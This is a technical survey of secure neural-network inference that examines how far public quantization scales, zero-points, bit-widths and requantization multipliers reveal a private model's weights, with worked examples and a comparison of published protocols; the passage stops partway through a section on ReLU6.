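# What public quantization parameters reveal about a private model in secure inference

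## Secure inference and quantization: the background

Secure inference uses cryptography to run a neural network when one party owns the network, another owns the input, and neither wants to share what it has. For example, a hospital might have a chest X-ray and a company might have a trained classifier. The protocol gives the hospital the classification without revealing the classifier's weights (the numbers produced by training) to the hospital or the X-ray to the company.

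The cryptography is slow. Quantization can speed it up by replacing a network's real-valued weights and intermediate results with small integers. Each array of integers comes with a scale, a zero-point and a bit-width, which are used to interpret it. Many secure inference protocols hide the integers but reveal these quantization parameters to all participants. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New PPML Paradigm for Quantized Models*, warn that publishing the scales "might cause severe privacy leakage" about the network.

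### The parties

In secure inference, a client holds the input and a model owner holds the trained network. In the client-server form, the two run the protocol directly with each other. In the outsourced form, they each split their data into random-looking pieces and send the pieces to two or three servers, which do the computation. The servers then send pieces of the result to the client, who combines them. *Secure Evaluation of Quantized Neural Networks* (Dalskov, Escudero and Keller, 2020) uses the outsourced form with two or three servers, and Lu and colleagues support both forms.

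Outsourcing is secure only if the servers do not collude, since two servers that pooled their pieces could read everything. It also changes who sees the public parameters, the values every computing party has in the clear. In the client-server form, any customer can read them because the client is a computing party, while in the outsourced form the servers can read them.

Secure inference needs much heavier cryptography with two servers that must each be protected from the other than with three servers of which at most one is dishonest. Dalskov and colleagues ran 16 image classifiers, and the largest took 3.5 seconds per classification with three servers and 2,147 seconds, about 36 minutes, with two.

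Both figures assume semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. This assumption is a limitation because, as Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026) point out in *CRISP*, a client who deviates from a protocol with only semi-honest security can extract model parameters. The limitation hardly matters for public quantization parameters, though, because a party can read them without deviating from the protocol.

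Model owners have several reasons to keep weights hidden. Training is expensive. Dalskov and colleagues cite an estimate of $61,000 to $250,000 for a single network in 2019. A client who had the weights could also copy the service and stop paying for it, which is a central concern in the threat model of *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025). *Private Quantised Neural Network Inference* (Eerikson, Laur and Pullonen-Raudvere, 2026) adds that weights can leak private training data. Some deployments don't need to hide the weights. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) treats a language model's weights as public by default and protects only the client's prompts. If a model is openly published, its quantization scales are public too.

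Biswas and colleagues build on homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It has been applied to language models with as many as 8 billion parameters, but *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) finds that encrypted inference is still roughly four orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference. Most of the protocols with public scales use secret sharing instead.

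### Secret sharing

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. Its standard tool is secret sharing. In additive secret sharing, the owner of a number splits it into random pieces that sum to it. All arithmetic is modulo 2^k, where k is the ring size in bits, so numbers wrap around to zero when they reach 2^k.

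For example, if k = 8, arithmetic is modulo 256. To share the number 25, its owner draws a random number, say 200, and gives it to the first server. The second server gets 25 − 200 = −175, which is 81 modulo 256. Each server's number is uniformly random on its own, so it reveals nothing about 25. Adding the two numbers gives 200 + 81 = 281, which is 25 modulo 256.

The servers can add two shared numbers without communicating. Suppose they hold 25 as the shares 200 and 81, and 7 as the shares 90 and 173, with all arithmetic modulo 256. The first server adds its two shares, 200 and 90, and gets 290, which reduces to 34. The second adds 81 and 173 and gets 254. These results are valid shares of the sum, since 34 + 254 = 288, which reduces to 32. The servers can also multiply a shared number by a constant they both know without communicating, since each server only has to multiply its own share.

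Multiplying two shared numbers is harder. The product (x_0 + x_1)(y_0 + y_1) contains the cross terms x_0·y_1 and x_1·y_0, and no single server has both factors of either. The usual fix, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses random numbers that the servers prepare beforehand. They hold shares of two random values a and b and of the product c = a·b, without knowing any of the three. To multiply x = 25 by y = 7 with a = 100 and b = 50, they exchange shares to reveal e = x − a = −75 and f = y − b = −43. This tells them nothing about x and y, because a and b are random. The product is then

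x·y = c + e·b + f·a + e·f = 5000 − 3750 − 4300 + 3225 = 175.

Each term on the right is a shared number, a shared number times a public one, or a public number, so the servers finish without further messages. Each multiplication takes one exchange, plus the preparation.

Neural networks consist largely of dot products, which are long sums of products, and some protocols compute a whole dot product with the same communication as a single multiplication. Dalskov and colleagues computed 100,000 dot products with three semi-honest servers, using 0.31 gigabytes of communication per server whether the dot products had 256 terms or 1,024.

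No such saving exists for truncation, which drops the lowest bits of a number and so divides it by a power of two. Dropping the two lowest bits of 25 should give 6. If each server truncates its own share, 200 becomes 50 and 81 becomes 20, which sum to 70. This is 64 too large because the sum of the original shares wrapped around 256, and 256 divided by 4 is 64. Shares that do not wrap can also give the wrong result. For example, 10 and 15 sum to 25, but they truncate to 2 and 3, which sum to 5 because the carry from the low bits is lost. Networks tolerate an error of one in the last place, but not an error of 64.

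To correct for the wrap, the servers must compute in shared form whether it happened, which requires them to exchange messages. CrypTFlow, an earlier secure inference system, avoids these messages by truncating locally, but Dalskov and colleagues say this works only if the top bits of the secret are zero. They propose a protocol that uses messages and whose result may be off by one. Their smallest network took 0.2 seconds on three servers with this protocol and 1.0 second with exact rounding.

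### What a security proof guarantees

Protocol designers usually use simulation to prove that the messages reveal nothing. *Pacifo* (2026), a system based on homomorphic encryption, uses a typical definition. The client's view consists of its input, its random choices and every message it received. The protocol is secure against the client if an efficient program, the simulator, can use the client's input and output alone to produce a fake view that no efficient test can distinguish from the real one. The client could then have generated such messages itself, so it learns nothing from receiving them. A second simulator does the same for the server.

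Practical protocols nearly always reveal a little more than the output, such as the number of layers. The designer therefore defines a leakage function, which lists everything the protocol may reveal, and gives that list to the simulator too. The theorem is then that nobody learns more than the output and what is on the list.

Ma and colleagues give an unusually explicit list. For each basic operation, it contains the number and bit-widths of the comparisons, the dimensions of the lookup tables, and the counts of multiplications and conversions. It also contains the masked values that the servers open, which are harmless because each has its own fresh random mask. The sizes and counts depend only on a public description of the operation, and Ma and colleagues include bit-widths and "scaling metadata" among its public parameters. Other designers give less detail. For example, *General Linear-Layer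 Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) proves that nothing leaks beyond the stated outputs and "public metadata".

The designer chooses the list, and the theorem holds for whatever is on it. One could put all the weights on the list and still prove the protocol secure. Ma and colleagues in effect do this, which is reasonable when only the prompts need protection. If the scales of a private model are on the list, the proof remains correct, but it provides no evidence that revealing them is harmless. Showing that it is harmless requires a separate argument about what someone could do with the scales.

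In Biswas and colleagues' protocol, the client asks the server for the layer sizes, the activation functions and one requantization scale per layer before the first query. Biswas and colleagues name this setup metadata as explicit leakage, and they also treat all bit-widths as public.

*TeleSparse* (2025), from a neighboring field, describes a system for proving that a hidden network produced a given output. Its simulator needs the sparsity ratio of the weights, which anyone can observe in the verification key. The paper calls this a form of leakage and discusses how to remove it. The sparsity ratio is similar to a quantization scale in that both are single numbers that summarize many private ones.

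The model's outputs also reveal information about it. A client can send many queries and train a copy on the answers. Simulation proofs don't rule this out, because the client is entitled to the answers. Biswas and colleagues note that all the approaches they compare leave these attacks out of scope.

### Quantization

The scheme in most of this literature comes from Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, who developed it at Google to run networks on phones. It relates a real value r to an integer q by

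r = s · (q − z).

The scale s is a positive real number, the distance between neighboring representable values. The zero-point z is the integer that stands for the real value zero. The bit-width fixes how many integers are available, 256 of them for 8 bits. (Some papers flip the sign of z, and Lu and colleagues use both signs in different places.)

Choosing s and z is called calibration. Jacob and colleagues start from the range of values that the integers must cover. For weights, they divide the distance between the smallest and largest weight in the array into 255 equal steps. If a layer's weights run from −1.28 to 1.27, the scale is 2.55/255 = 0.01 and the zero-point is 128. For activations, the values that pass from layer to layer, they average the ranges observed over thousands of training steps.

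A layer computes dot products y = Σ w_i·x_i of weights and inputs. Substituting the quantization formula for each of the three quantities gives

s_y · (q_y − z_y) = s_w · s_x · Σ (q_w − z_w)(q_x − z_x),

and solving for the output integer gives

q_y = z_y + M · Σ (q_w − z_w)(q_x − z_x), with M = s_w·s_x/s_y.

The sum involves only integers. The three scales combine into a single factor M, the requantization multiplier, which converts the sum's large integer result into the small integer that the next layer takes as input.

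Here is a dot product with two terms:

| | Scale | Zero-point | Real values | Integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.01 | 128 | 0.50, −0.30 | 178, 98 |
| Inputs | 0.02 | 10 | 1.20, 0.70 | 70, 45 |
| Output | 0.05 | 20 | 0.39 | to be computed |

Subtracting the zero-points leaves 50 and −30 for the weights and 60 and 35 for the inputs. The sum is 50·60 − 30·35 = 1950. The multiplier is 0.01·0.02/0.05 = 0.004, and 0.004·1950 = 7.8, which rounds to 8. Adding the output zero-point gives the integer 28. This integer represents 0.05·(28 − 20) = 0.40, which differs from the exact answer of 0.39 because of rounding.

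Many layers add a constant, called a bias, to each dot product before the multiplication by M. Jacob and colleagues store the bias with scale s_w·s_x and zero-point 0, so a bias of 0.10 would become 0.10/0.0002 = 500 and be added to the 1950.

M itself is not an integer. Jacob and colleagues found that in practice it always lies between 0 and 1, so they write it as a power of two times a number between one half and one, for example 0.004 = 2^−7 · 0.512. They then store 0.512 as the integer nearest to 0.512 · 2^31, which is 1,099,511,628. Multiplying by M means multiplying by this integer and dropping the lowest 38 bits (truncation), with a small correction so that the result rounds to nearest. Both steps are trivial on a phone, but in secure inference every truncation requires the servers to exchange messages. If every server knows M, the multiplication requires no messages and the number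 of bits to drop is public. Hiding M makes both steps require more communication.

The intermediate values also determine the ring size. In the example, 1950 times the stored multiplier already takes 41 bits, although every weight and input fits in 8. Dalskov and colleagues needed a ring of 72 bits for their 8-bit networks.

Biswas and colleagues send the client a scale, and the client divides the output of each layer by it and rounds. With zero-points of 0, this scale therefore equals 1/M, or 250 for the scales in the table.

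### Scales per tensor, per channel and per group

A single scale can apply to many weights or few. Jacob and colleagues use per-tensor quantization, which gives each tensor (an array of numbers with any number of dimensions) of weights or activations one scale and one zero-point. Dalskov and colleagues and Eerikson and colleagues also work with it.

A single scale for a whole layer works poorly when the layer's output channels have weights of very different sizes. Each channel has its own set of weights, and Jacob and colleagues report that the ranges of these sets can differ by a factor of more than 100. Suppose the weights of one channel reach 1.0 in absolute value and those of another reach only 0.01. A shared scale of 1/127, about 0.0079, suits the first channel, but it rounds every weight in the second to −1, 0 or 1.

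Per-channel quantization gives each output channel its own weight scale. The arithmetic barely changes, because each dot product belongs to one channel. The servers still apply the multiplier after the sum, but channel c now has its own multiplier, M_c = s_w,c·s_x/s_y.

Per-group quantization goes further and splits each channel into groups of consecutive weights, often 128, each with its own scale. It is common for large language models with 4-bit weights. The scales no longer factor out of the dot product, so the servers have to sum each group separately, multiply each partial sum by its group's scale, and then add the results.

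The granularity of the scales determines how many numbers a protocol with public scales discloses. A layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. It has one weight scale if the whole tensor shares a scale, 4,096 if each channel has its own, and 131,072 if each group of 128 weights has its own.

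## Why protocols make quantization parameters public, and which ones do

Protocols make scales public because hiding them can add more work than quantization saves. If the requantization multiplier M is private and real-valued, every output of a layer needs a secure multiplication, a ring large enough for the product, and a truncation. If M is public, the multiplication needs no messages, but the larger ring and the truncation are still needed. If M is also a power of two, such as 2^−8, the parties skip the multiplication and only drop a known number of bits, in this case eight.

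### The cost of a private scale

*Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (Keller and Sun, 2021) gives rough estimates of the work each basic operation takes. If a secure multiplication of two integers takes 1 unit of work, an addition takes about 0.1, a comparison about 10 and a division about 100. Multiplying two fractional numbers also takes about 10, because the parties store each fraction as an integer with a fixed number of bits after the binary point and have to truncate the product, which has twice as many. Multiplying an output by a private M requires the same extra work.

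*Ditto* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on one layer of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The layer multiplies an 8 by 768 matrix of activations by a 768 by 3,072 matrix of weights. The standard version uses 64-bit numbers throughout. The quantized version multiplies 8-bit integers, adds up the products in 32 bits, multiplies each sum by a scale and clips the result to the range from −128 to 127. The quantized version needed less communication for the dot products, but scaling and clipping added more communication than this saved.

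Wu and colleagues use three servers and a form of secret sharing in which each server sends one number per dot product. The layer has 8 · 3,072 = 24,576 outputs, so going from 64 to 32 bits means each server sends 4 fewer bytes per output, or about 98 kilobytes less in total. If the scale is private, each server has to send at least 4 more bytes per output to multiply by it, which cancels the whole reduction before the servers have truncated or clipped anything.

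Making the scale public removes this multiplication, but the servers must still clip each shared output by comparing it with the two limits. Wu and colleagues avoid both steps by fixing all scales in advance as powers of two and keeping the results in rings wide enough that they do not need clipping.

A real-valued multiplier, whether public or private, also needs a larger ring. The sum of 768 products of 8-bit integers fits in 25 bits, but multiplying it by a 31-bit multiplier can give a 56-bit result. The parties can use a 64-bit ring from the start, in which case the dot products take as much work as before, or they can switch from a 32-bit ring to a 64-bit ring after the dot product.

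Switching to a larger ring is slow because shares from a smaller ring usually add up to the wrong number there. For example, 200 and 81 are shares of 25 modulo 256, but modulo 65,536 they sum to 281. The parties have to find out whether the sum wrapped around, without revealing the number. Lu and colleagues say this takes about as much work as extracting the top bit of a shared number, which is one of the slower steps in these protocols. In the protocol of Wu and colleagues, going from 32 to 64 bits takes three rounds of messages and 160 bits per number.

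Moving shares to a smaller ring is much easier if the number of bits to drop is public. Truncating the shares 200 and 81 by two bits gave 70 instead of 6, an error of 64. The error disappears if the servers then continue modulo 64, because 70 is 6 modulo 64. Wu and colleagues use this to convert 64-bit numbers with 18 bits after the binary point into 32-bit numbers with 8. Each server drops the ten lowest bits of its shares, keeps the lowest 32 bits of what remains, and sends nothing. The result can be off by a unit or two in the last place. This works only because every server knows to drop ten bits.

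Truncation takes more communication in the client-server form. Many of these protocols use oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver gets one of them, without learning the other or revealing which one it took. *UFO* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the communication that truncation needs. With a security parameter of 128, dropping 8 bits from one 32-bit number takes roughly 5,000 bits of communication, or roughly 1,300 if the parties can also discard the top 8 bits.

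Even with public power-of-two scales, rescaling can use up the savings from small integers. *PrivQuant* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares two earlier client-server systems on a block of ResNet-50, an image classifier. CrypTFlow2 used 37-bit numbers everywhere. SiRNN used 16-bit numbers and public power-of-two scales, but it needed about as much communication or more, because converting between bit-widths and scales offset the savings, especially where the network adds two arrays that have different scales. By simplifying these conversions and choosing bit-widths to reduce communication, PrivQuant cut communication to about one eleventh of SiRNN's. Since conversions can offset the savings even when scales are public, designers have little room for the extra communication that private scales would require.

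Bit-widths are public because the client can infer them by counting oblivious transfers. In the protocol of Zeng and colleagues, the client takes part in one transfer for each bit of a weight, so a 4-bit weight takes four transfers and an 8-bit weight takes eight. To hide the bit-widths, the model owner would have to pad every layer to the largest bit-width in the network. If that were 8 bits, padding would quadruple the number of transfers for a layer with 2-bit weights.

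Power-of-two scales also reduce accuracy, as Lu and colleagues point out. Weights that run from −1.28 to 1.27, as in the earlier example, have an 8-bit scale of 0.01. The nearest powers of two are 2^−7, about 0.0078, and 2^−6, about 0.0156. The smaller one covers a range of only 1.99, which is too narrow for these weights, while the larger one covers them with steps 56% wider than necessary. Model owners can often recover the lost accuracy by training the network further with the coarser numbers.

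### Constants, calibrated values and per-input values

Whether a public parameter reveals anything depends on how the designer or the model owner chose it.

Some public parameters are the same for every model or follow from the sizes of the layers, which nearly all protocols reveal anyway. Xu and colleagues describe CrypTFlow2, for example, as using one format for all layers, such as 37-bit numbers with 13 bits after the binary point. These two numbers reveal how the system represents fractions, but essentially nothing about the weights.

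Other parameters are calibrated to one trained model. For activations with b bits, Lu and colleagues compute the scale from the smallest and largest output that an operation gives on sample inputs, t_min and t_max:

s = (t_max − t_min)/2^b.

Anyone who knows s and b can reverse the calculation. If the scale of an 8-bit output is 0.02, the recorded outputs spanned 0.02 · 256 = 5.12. The span depends on the weights, so publishing the scale reveals something about them.

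Finally, a system can recompute its scales for each input, which practitioners call dynamic quantization. It is popular outside cryptography because the scales always fit the current values. Wu and colleagues rule it out for secure inference because the servers would have to find the largest and smallest of many shared numbers in every layer. Publishing the scales would also reveal information about the client's data, since they depend on it. They depend on the weights too, so a client could learn about the model by choosing inputs and reading the scales.

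Per-input scales can also leak data between users. *Quantamination* (2026) describes how this happens when a server processes several users' inputs in the same batch. Suppose the batch shares one scale, equal to its largest value divided by 127. If the largest value is 1.0, the scale is about 0.008 and a value of 0.03 becomes the integer 4. If another user's data contains a 10, the scale rises to about 0.08 and the same 0.03 becomes 0. The first user's result therefore depends on the second user's data. This is a risk to users more than to the model owner, and secure inference protocols mostly avoid it by fixing their scales before the first query.

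For a model owner who wants to know what a protocol gives away, calibrated values are therefore the ones to look for.

### Systems that publish constants

*QUOTIENT* (Agrawal, Kusner and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-party system for training and inference. Every weight is −1, 0 or 1 during inference, so the weights need no calibrated scale. Activations have 8 bits. After each layer, the parties divide the activations by 2^α to keep them from growing. The integer α depends only on the dimensions of the weight matrix, so two models with the same layer sizes have the same α, whatever their weights are. Agrawal and colleagues call α a "public data-independent value".

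Training also requires scales that depend on data. To keep the gradients (the numbers that say how to change each weight) within 8 bits, the parties divide them by the smallest power of two that is at least as large as the largest gradient. Agrawal and colleagues keep this power of two private by dividing inside a garbled circuit, a technique that lets two parties evaluate a circuit of logic gates without seeing the values on its wires. Dividing by a power of two shifts the bits. Shifting by a public amount requires no gates, because it only changes which wire goes where. To shift by a private amount, the circuit has to compute every possible shift and then select the right one. With 8-bit numbers there are few possible shifts, so the extra computation is acceptable.

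In the system of Keller and Sun, several parties train a network together without any of them seeing the data or the resulting weights. All fractional numbers have the same scale, 2^−16, and a total length of 31 bits. Keller and Sun explain how they arrived at these numbers:

- With 8 bits after the binary point, training failed to converge. With more than 16, accuracy did not improve.
- Their division algorithm requires the total length to be about twice the number of bits after the binary point, and less than half the ring size.
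- A ring size of 64 bits suits ordinary processors, which work with 64-bit words.

None of these reasons depends on a particular model's weights. The parties also fix the scale before training starts, when the weights are still random, so nobody could have calibrated it to the final weights. Someone who sees the scale learns at most that 16 bits were enough for the networks in the experiments, which classified handwritten digits and small photographs. One of these networks reached 99.2% accuracy on the digits, so a model can be accurate with a single fixed scale.

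Wu and colleagues use two number formats. Matrix multiplications and other operations that tolerate low precision use 32-bit numbers with 8 fractional bits. Operations that need more precision, such as exponentials and the final prediction layer, use 64-bit numbers with 18 fractional bits. They call this layer-wise quantization, but they choose the format by type of operation and don't fit a scale to each layer. They used the same two formats for two sizes each of BERT and GPT-2, both older language models. The three servers must know the formats to convert numbers between them. The client only splits its input into secret shares and combines the shares of the result.

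Fixed formats did not reduce accuracy much on most tasks. Wu and colleagues first trained each quantized model to imitate the original. With quantization as the only change, the smaller BERT's score went from 91.6 to 91.7 on a question-answering task and from 57.1 to 54.2 on a small grammar data set. Secure inference with BERT became 1.4 to 1.6 times faster.

Xu and colleagues describe XONN (Riazi et al., 2019) as using binary weights and activations, which reduces communication but lowers accuracy considerably. In a binary layer, each dot product becomes +1 or −1 depending on its sign. Multiplying by a positive scale doesn't change the sign, so 1950 and 0.004 · 1950 both give +1. If the layer adds a bias first, the output depends on whether the dot product exceeds a threshold. This threshold differs between models, but a protocol can keep it private, as it does the weights. A binary network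 of this type therefore needs no public calibrated scale.

### Systems that publish calibrated values

The clearest case of public quantization parameters is the protocol by Biswas and colleagues, which sends the client one requantization scale per layer before the first query. The scales are real numbers from one trained model, and the client reads them directly. The newer client-server systems with mixed bit-widths are harder to judge because their threat models cover scales in less detail.

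Xu and colleagues restrict all scales to powers of two and set all zero-points to 0. In their threat model, the server holds the weights and the parties share the activations. They do not state whether the client knows the scales and bit-widths, but the protocol requires the client to know them. The requantization step takes the old and new bit-widths and scales as parameters, and both parties have to know how many bits to drop. The parties also have to agree on which of them acts as the sender in each layer's oblivious transfers, which depends on the layer's dimensions and bit-widths.

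The client does not need to know every scale individually. The number of bits to drop after a dot product depends only on s_w·s_x/s_y, so the client could do its part knowing just that value. Where the network adds two arrays, the client needs the ratio of their scales.

Zeng and colleagues explicitly assume that both parties know the number of layers and each layer's type, shape and bit-widths. They do not list scales, but their requantization step takes scales as parameters in the same way.

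The bit-widths of Zeng and colleagues depend on the model. Some layers tolerate rounding better than others, so the owner looks for the assignment of bit-widths that does the least damage within a limit on total communication. The owner estimates the damage to each layer as the product of two numbers:

- the layer's sensitivity, which measures how sharply the training loss curves when the weights change (the average trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives)
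- the squared rounding error of the layer's weights at the given bit-width.

Both depend on the trained weights. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues fixed the activation bit-width and searched only over the weight bit-widths, so the weight bit-widths distinguish one model from another.

Their protocol also appears to reveal which layers contain outliers, meaning weights much larger than the rest. Normally, the four bits of a 4-bit weight count for 8, 4, 2 and 1. In layers with outliers, Zeng and colleagues let the top bit count for 16 instead, which widens the range without adding a bit. The parties process each bit separately, multiply each result by its bit's value, and add up the products. The client has to do this multiplication on its own shares, so it can tell which layers use 16. Zeng and colleagues do not list this among the things both parties know.

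Concrete ML, Zama's library for running models on encrypted data, also gives calibrated values to the client. Its developers say that the client holds scales and zero-points in the clear. The client needs at least the input and output parameters, because it has to convert its data to integers before encryption and convert the decrypted result back to real numbers. These are less sensitive than the scales between layers, because a client that sends enough queries can observe the range of the outputs anyway but normally never sees the values inside the network.

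The table compares the systems. "Implied" means that the parties need the value to run the protocol, but the designers do not list it as public.

| System | Public parameters | What determines them | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| XONN | No calibrated scale needed | Binary arithmetic | Client and server |
| QUOTIENT, Agrawal and colleagues | One power of two per layer | Layer dimensions | Both computing parties |
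| Keller and Sun | One scale, 2^−16 | Accuracy in tests, division algorithm, processor word size | All computing parties |
| Ditto, Wu and colleagues | Two scales, 2^−8 and 2^−18 | Type of operation | Three servers |
| PrivQuant, Xu and colleagues | Bit-widths and power-of-two rescaling (implied) | The model | Client and server |
| UFO, Zeng and colleagues | Bit-widths (stated), rescaling and layers with outliers (implied) | The model | Client and server |
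| Concrete ML | Scales and zero-points | The model and sample data | Client |
| Biswas and colleagues | Bit-widths and one real-valued scale per layer | The model and sample data | Client |

### The charge of "massive data leakage"

Lu et al. write that some earlier work makes the scales public, "which causes massive data leakage on the model". They attribute this work to Riazi et al., Agrawal et al. and Keller et al., most likely meaning XONN, QUOTIENT and *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning*. They give no attack or measurement to support the claim.

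In two of these systems, the public parameters would not help an attacker recover the weights. Agrawal and colleagues publish an exponent that depends only on layer sizes and keep their data-dependent scales private. Keller and Sun use the same single scale for every network they trained.

The conclusion about XONN is less certain, because the argument above is based on how binary networks work, not on a list of what XONN reveals. If XONN published its thresholds, it would reveal information about the model. But thresholds are separate from scales, and making scales public would not require publishing the thresholds.

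Lu and colleagues are right that private scales add overhead, which explains why earlier designers avoided them. They are also right that a public scale can leak information, but they do not distinguish constants from calibrated values. Their own scales are real numbers that the owner calibrates for each operation, and publishing them would reveal the range of every intermediate result to the client. Lu and colleagues keep these scales private by building them into lookup tables. Their warning applies better to the protocol of Biswas and colleagues, where the client receives calibrated scales, and to a lesser extent to the mixed bit-width systems, where the client learns only bit-widths and powers of two.

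## What a public scale says about the weights

A public weight scale usually reveals the size of the largest weight it covers, because anyone who knows the calibration formula can invert the scale, as with the activation scale in the previous section. In many protocols, however, the parties see only the requantization multiplier M, which combines three scales. In a simple chain of layers, M does not determine any single weight scale.

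### From the scale back to the range

In symmetric quantization the zero-point is 0. With 8 bits, the weights become integers from −127 to 127, and the owner chooses the scale so that the largest weight in absolute value lands on the end of this range:

s = max|W|/127.

Multiplying a layer's public scale by 127 recovers the largest absolute value among its weights. If the scale is 0.004, that value is 127 · 0.004 = 0.508. All the layer's weights therefore lie between −0.508 and 0.508, and at least one of the secret integers is 127 or −127. The scale does not reveal which weight has the largest absolute value, or its sign.

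With an asymmetric range, the scale and zero-point together give both ends. The 8-bit integers run from 0 to 255, so

min = s · (0 − z) and max = s · (255 − z).

The layer in the earlier example had s = 0.01 and z = 128, which gives a weight range of −1.28 to 1.27. These endpoints can be off by about half a step, because Jacob and colleagues shift the range slightly so that the real value zero falls exactly on an integer. For example, weights ranging from −1.283 to 1.267 would have the same scale and zero-point.

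The recovered range describes the deployed weights, which can differ from the trained ones. Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales each channel's outputs. Jacob and colleagues fold this rescaling into the weights before quantizing them, so the scale reflects the largest folded weight. Their activation ranges are averages, so inverting an activation scale gives a typical range rather than the largest value that occurred.

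Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, make the same observation about weights. Their scale is the reciprocal of the one used here, the number that turns a weight into an integer, so 0.004 becomes 250. They point out that one of the integers must correspond to the largest or smallest weight, so an attacker "already has information about one of the weights". (Their formula has 2^b − 1 in the numerator, or 255 for 8 bits. Symmetric signed integers need 127. Using 255 would give a largest weight of 1.02 in the example, about twice the true value.)

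The scale reveals the absolute value of the largest weight. Even without the scale, an attacker who knows the calibration rule knows that some quantized weight is ±127, because this is true of every tensor calibrated to its largest weight.

Knowing that at least one integer is ±127 rarely helps an attacker. Some networks for phones have channels with only nine weights, and nine integers from −127 to 127 have about 2^72 possible combinations. If each channel has its own scale, the attacker can rule out every combination without a 127 or −127, which leaves about 2^68. With 1,000 weights, more than 99.9% of the combinations contain a 127 or −127, so the attacker can rule out almost none of them.

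Horvath and colleagues add that quantization often splits a tensor into blocks with separate scales, and that an attacker who knows the block size learns something about the weights in each block. If the scales are public, the attacker knows the magnitude of one weight per block and an upper limit on the magnitudes of the others.

The closest measured attack targets users' inputs, not weights. *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) measured the leak between users who share a batch and its scale. An attacker recovered 99.6% to 100% of a victim's tokens, the word pieces a language model reads. The attacker saw the scale's effect on their own output probabilities but not the scale itself.

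The attack works because the vocabulary is public, so the attacker can try each possible token in the victim's place and keep the one that reproduces the observed output. The attacker has no comparable list of candidates for a private model's weights, unless they suspect the model is a copy of a public one. The experiment therefore shows that a scale can identify data from a known list, but not that it can reconstruct unknown weights.

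### Scales that do not show the largest weight

The inversion works only if the owner set the scale from the largest weight, a method called max calibration. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) compares it with two methods that cut off extreme values. Percentile calibration chooses a range that covers a fixed share of the values, such as 99.99%, and entropy calibration chooses the range that best preserves their statistical distribution. Both methods move values outside the range to its ends, so 127 · s gives the cutoff instead of the largest original value. But for 8-bit weights, the paper recommends max calibration with one scale per channel, so the inversion works on models that follow this advice.

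An owner can also choose the scale that minimizes the average squared rounding error. *Training Multi-bit Quantized and Binarized Networks with A Learnable Symmetric Quantizer* (2021) explains that for common bell-shaped distributions, one can calculate the best scale for a standard deviation of 1 and multiply it by the standard deviation of the actual weights. Such a scale reveals how spread out the weights are. For example, if the best scale for a standard deviation of 1 were 0.3, a public scale of 0.006 would imply a standard deviation of 0.02.

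Some owners train the scale together with the weights. In the method of Esser, McKinstry and colleagues (2019), in *Learned Step Size Quantization*, the scale starts at

s = 2 · mean|W|/√Q,

where Q is the largest positive integer available, 127 for 8 bits. A starting scale of 0.004 would imply an average absolute weight of about 0.023. Training then adjusts the scale to improve the network's accuracy. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) describes the adjustment as a compromise between two errors: a small scale cuts off more large weights, while a large scale rounds all weights more coarsely. The final scale depends on the training data and on every other layer, so no formula turns it back into a property of the weights.

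The starting formula may still give a fair estimate for 8-bit networks, because Esser and colleagues trained them for only one pass through the data. They trained 2- to 4-bit networks for 90 passes, which gives the scales more time to change. Learned scales need not reduce accuracy much. A 4-bit ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of test images correctly, compared with 76.9% for the unquantized network.

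Each of these scales still reveals an upper limit on the size of the weights. Each weight in the deployed network is s times an integer between −127 and 127, so none can exceed 127 · s in absolute value, however the owner chose s. The limit can be very loose. With the starting formula of Esser and colleagues and 8 bits, it is more than 22 times the average absolute weight, well above the largest weight in a layer with a bell-shaped distribution.

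### When only the multiplier is public

Biswas and colleagues, for example, send the client 1/M for each layer, not the three scales that M combines. Simple algebra on the definition of M shows how much it reveals about the weight scales.

Take a network with L layers in a row. Call the weight scales s_1 to s_L, the scale of the network's input a_0, and the scale of the activations after layer i a_i. Each layer then gives one equation:

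M_i = s_i · a_(i−1)/a_i.

Suppose the attacker knows a_0 and a_L, as a client normally does. This leaves L weight scales and L − 1 activation scales unknown, or 2L − 1 unknowns in L equations. Multiplying all the equations together cancels the activation scales between layers:

M_1 · M_2 · … · M_L = s_1 · s_2 · … · s_L · a_0/a_L.

The attacker can therefore calculate the product of the weight scales, but the multipliers place no other restriction on them. For any positive weight scales with that product, the first equation gives a_1, the second gives a_2, and so on, and the last gives the correct a_L.

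For example, these two networks have three layers, an input scale of 0.02 and an output scale of 0.05:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight scales | 0.01, 0.005, 0.002 | 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 |
| Activation scales after layers 1 and 2 | 0.05, 0.125 | 0.01, 0.025 |
| Largest weight in each layer | 1.27, 0.635, 0.254 | 0.254, 0.635, 1.27 |
| Multipliers | 0.004, 0.002, 0.005 | 0.004, 0.002, 0.005 |

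The largest weight in the first layer is five times larger in network A than in network B, but the multipliers are identical. The attacker can calculate from the multipliers that the weight scales have a geometric mean of about 0.0046, and therefore that the largest weights have a geometric mean of about 0.59.

An attacker can also guess among the solutions, some of which are much more plausible than others because trained networks rarely have weights in the thousands. Part of the ambiguity may not matter to someone copying the model, since doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's often leaves the output unchanged.

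### When the multiplier reveals more

The ambiguity exists because the attacker does not know the activation scales between layers. Some common designs fix these scales or make them cancel out.

**ReLU6.** Many networks for phones apply ReLU6 after each layer, which replaces negative values with 0 and values above 6 with 6. Dalskov and colleagues note that a scale of 6/255 with a zero-point of 0 performs this step at no extra cost, because the 8-bit integers then cover exactly the range from 0 to 6. If a layer's input and output both use this scale, the two cancel:

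M = s · (6/255)/(6/255) = s.

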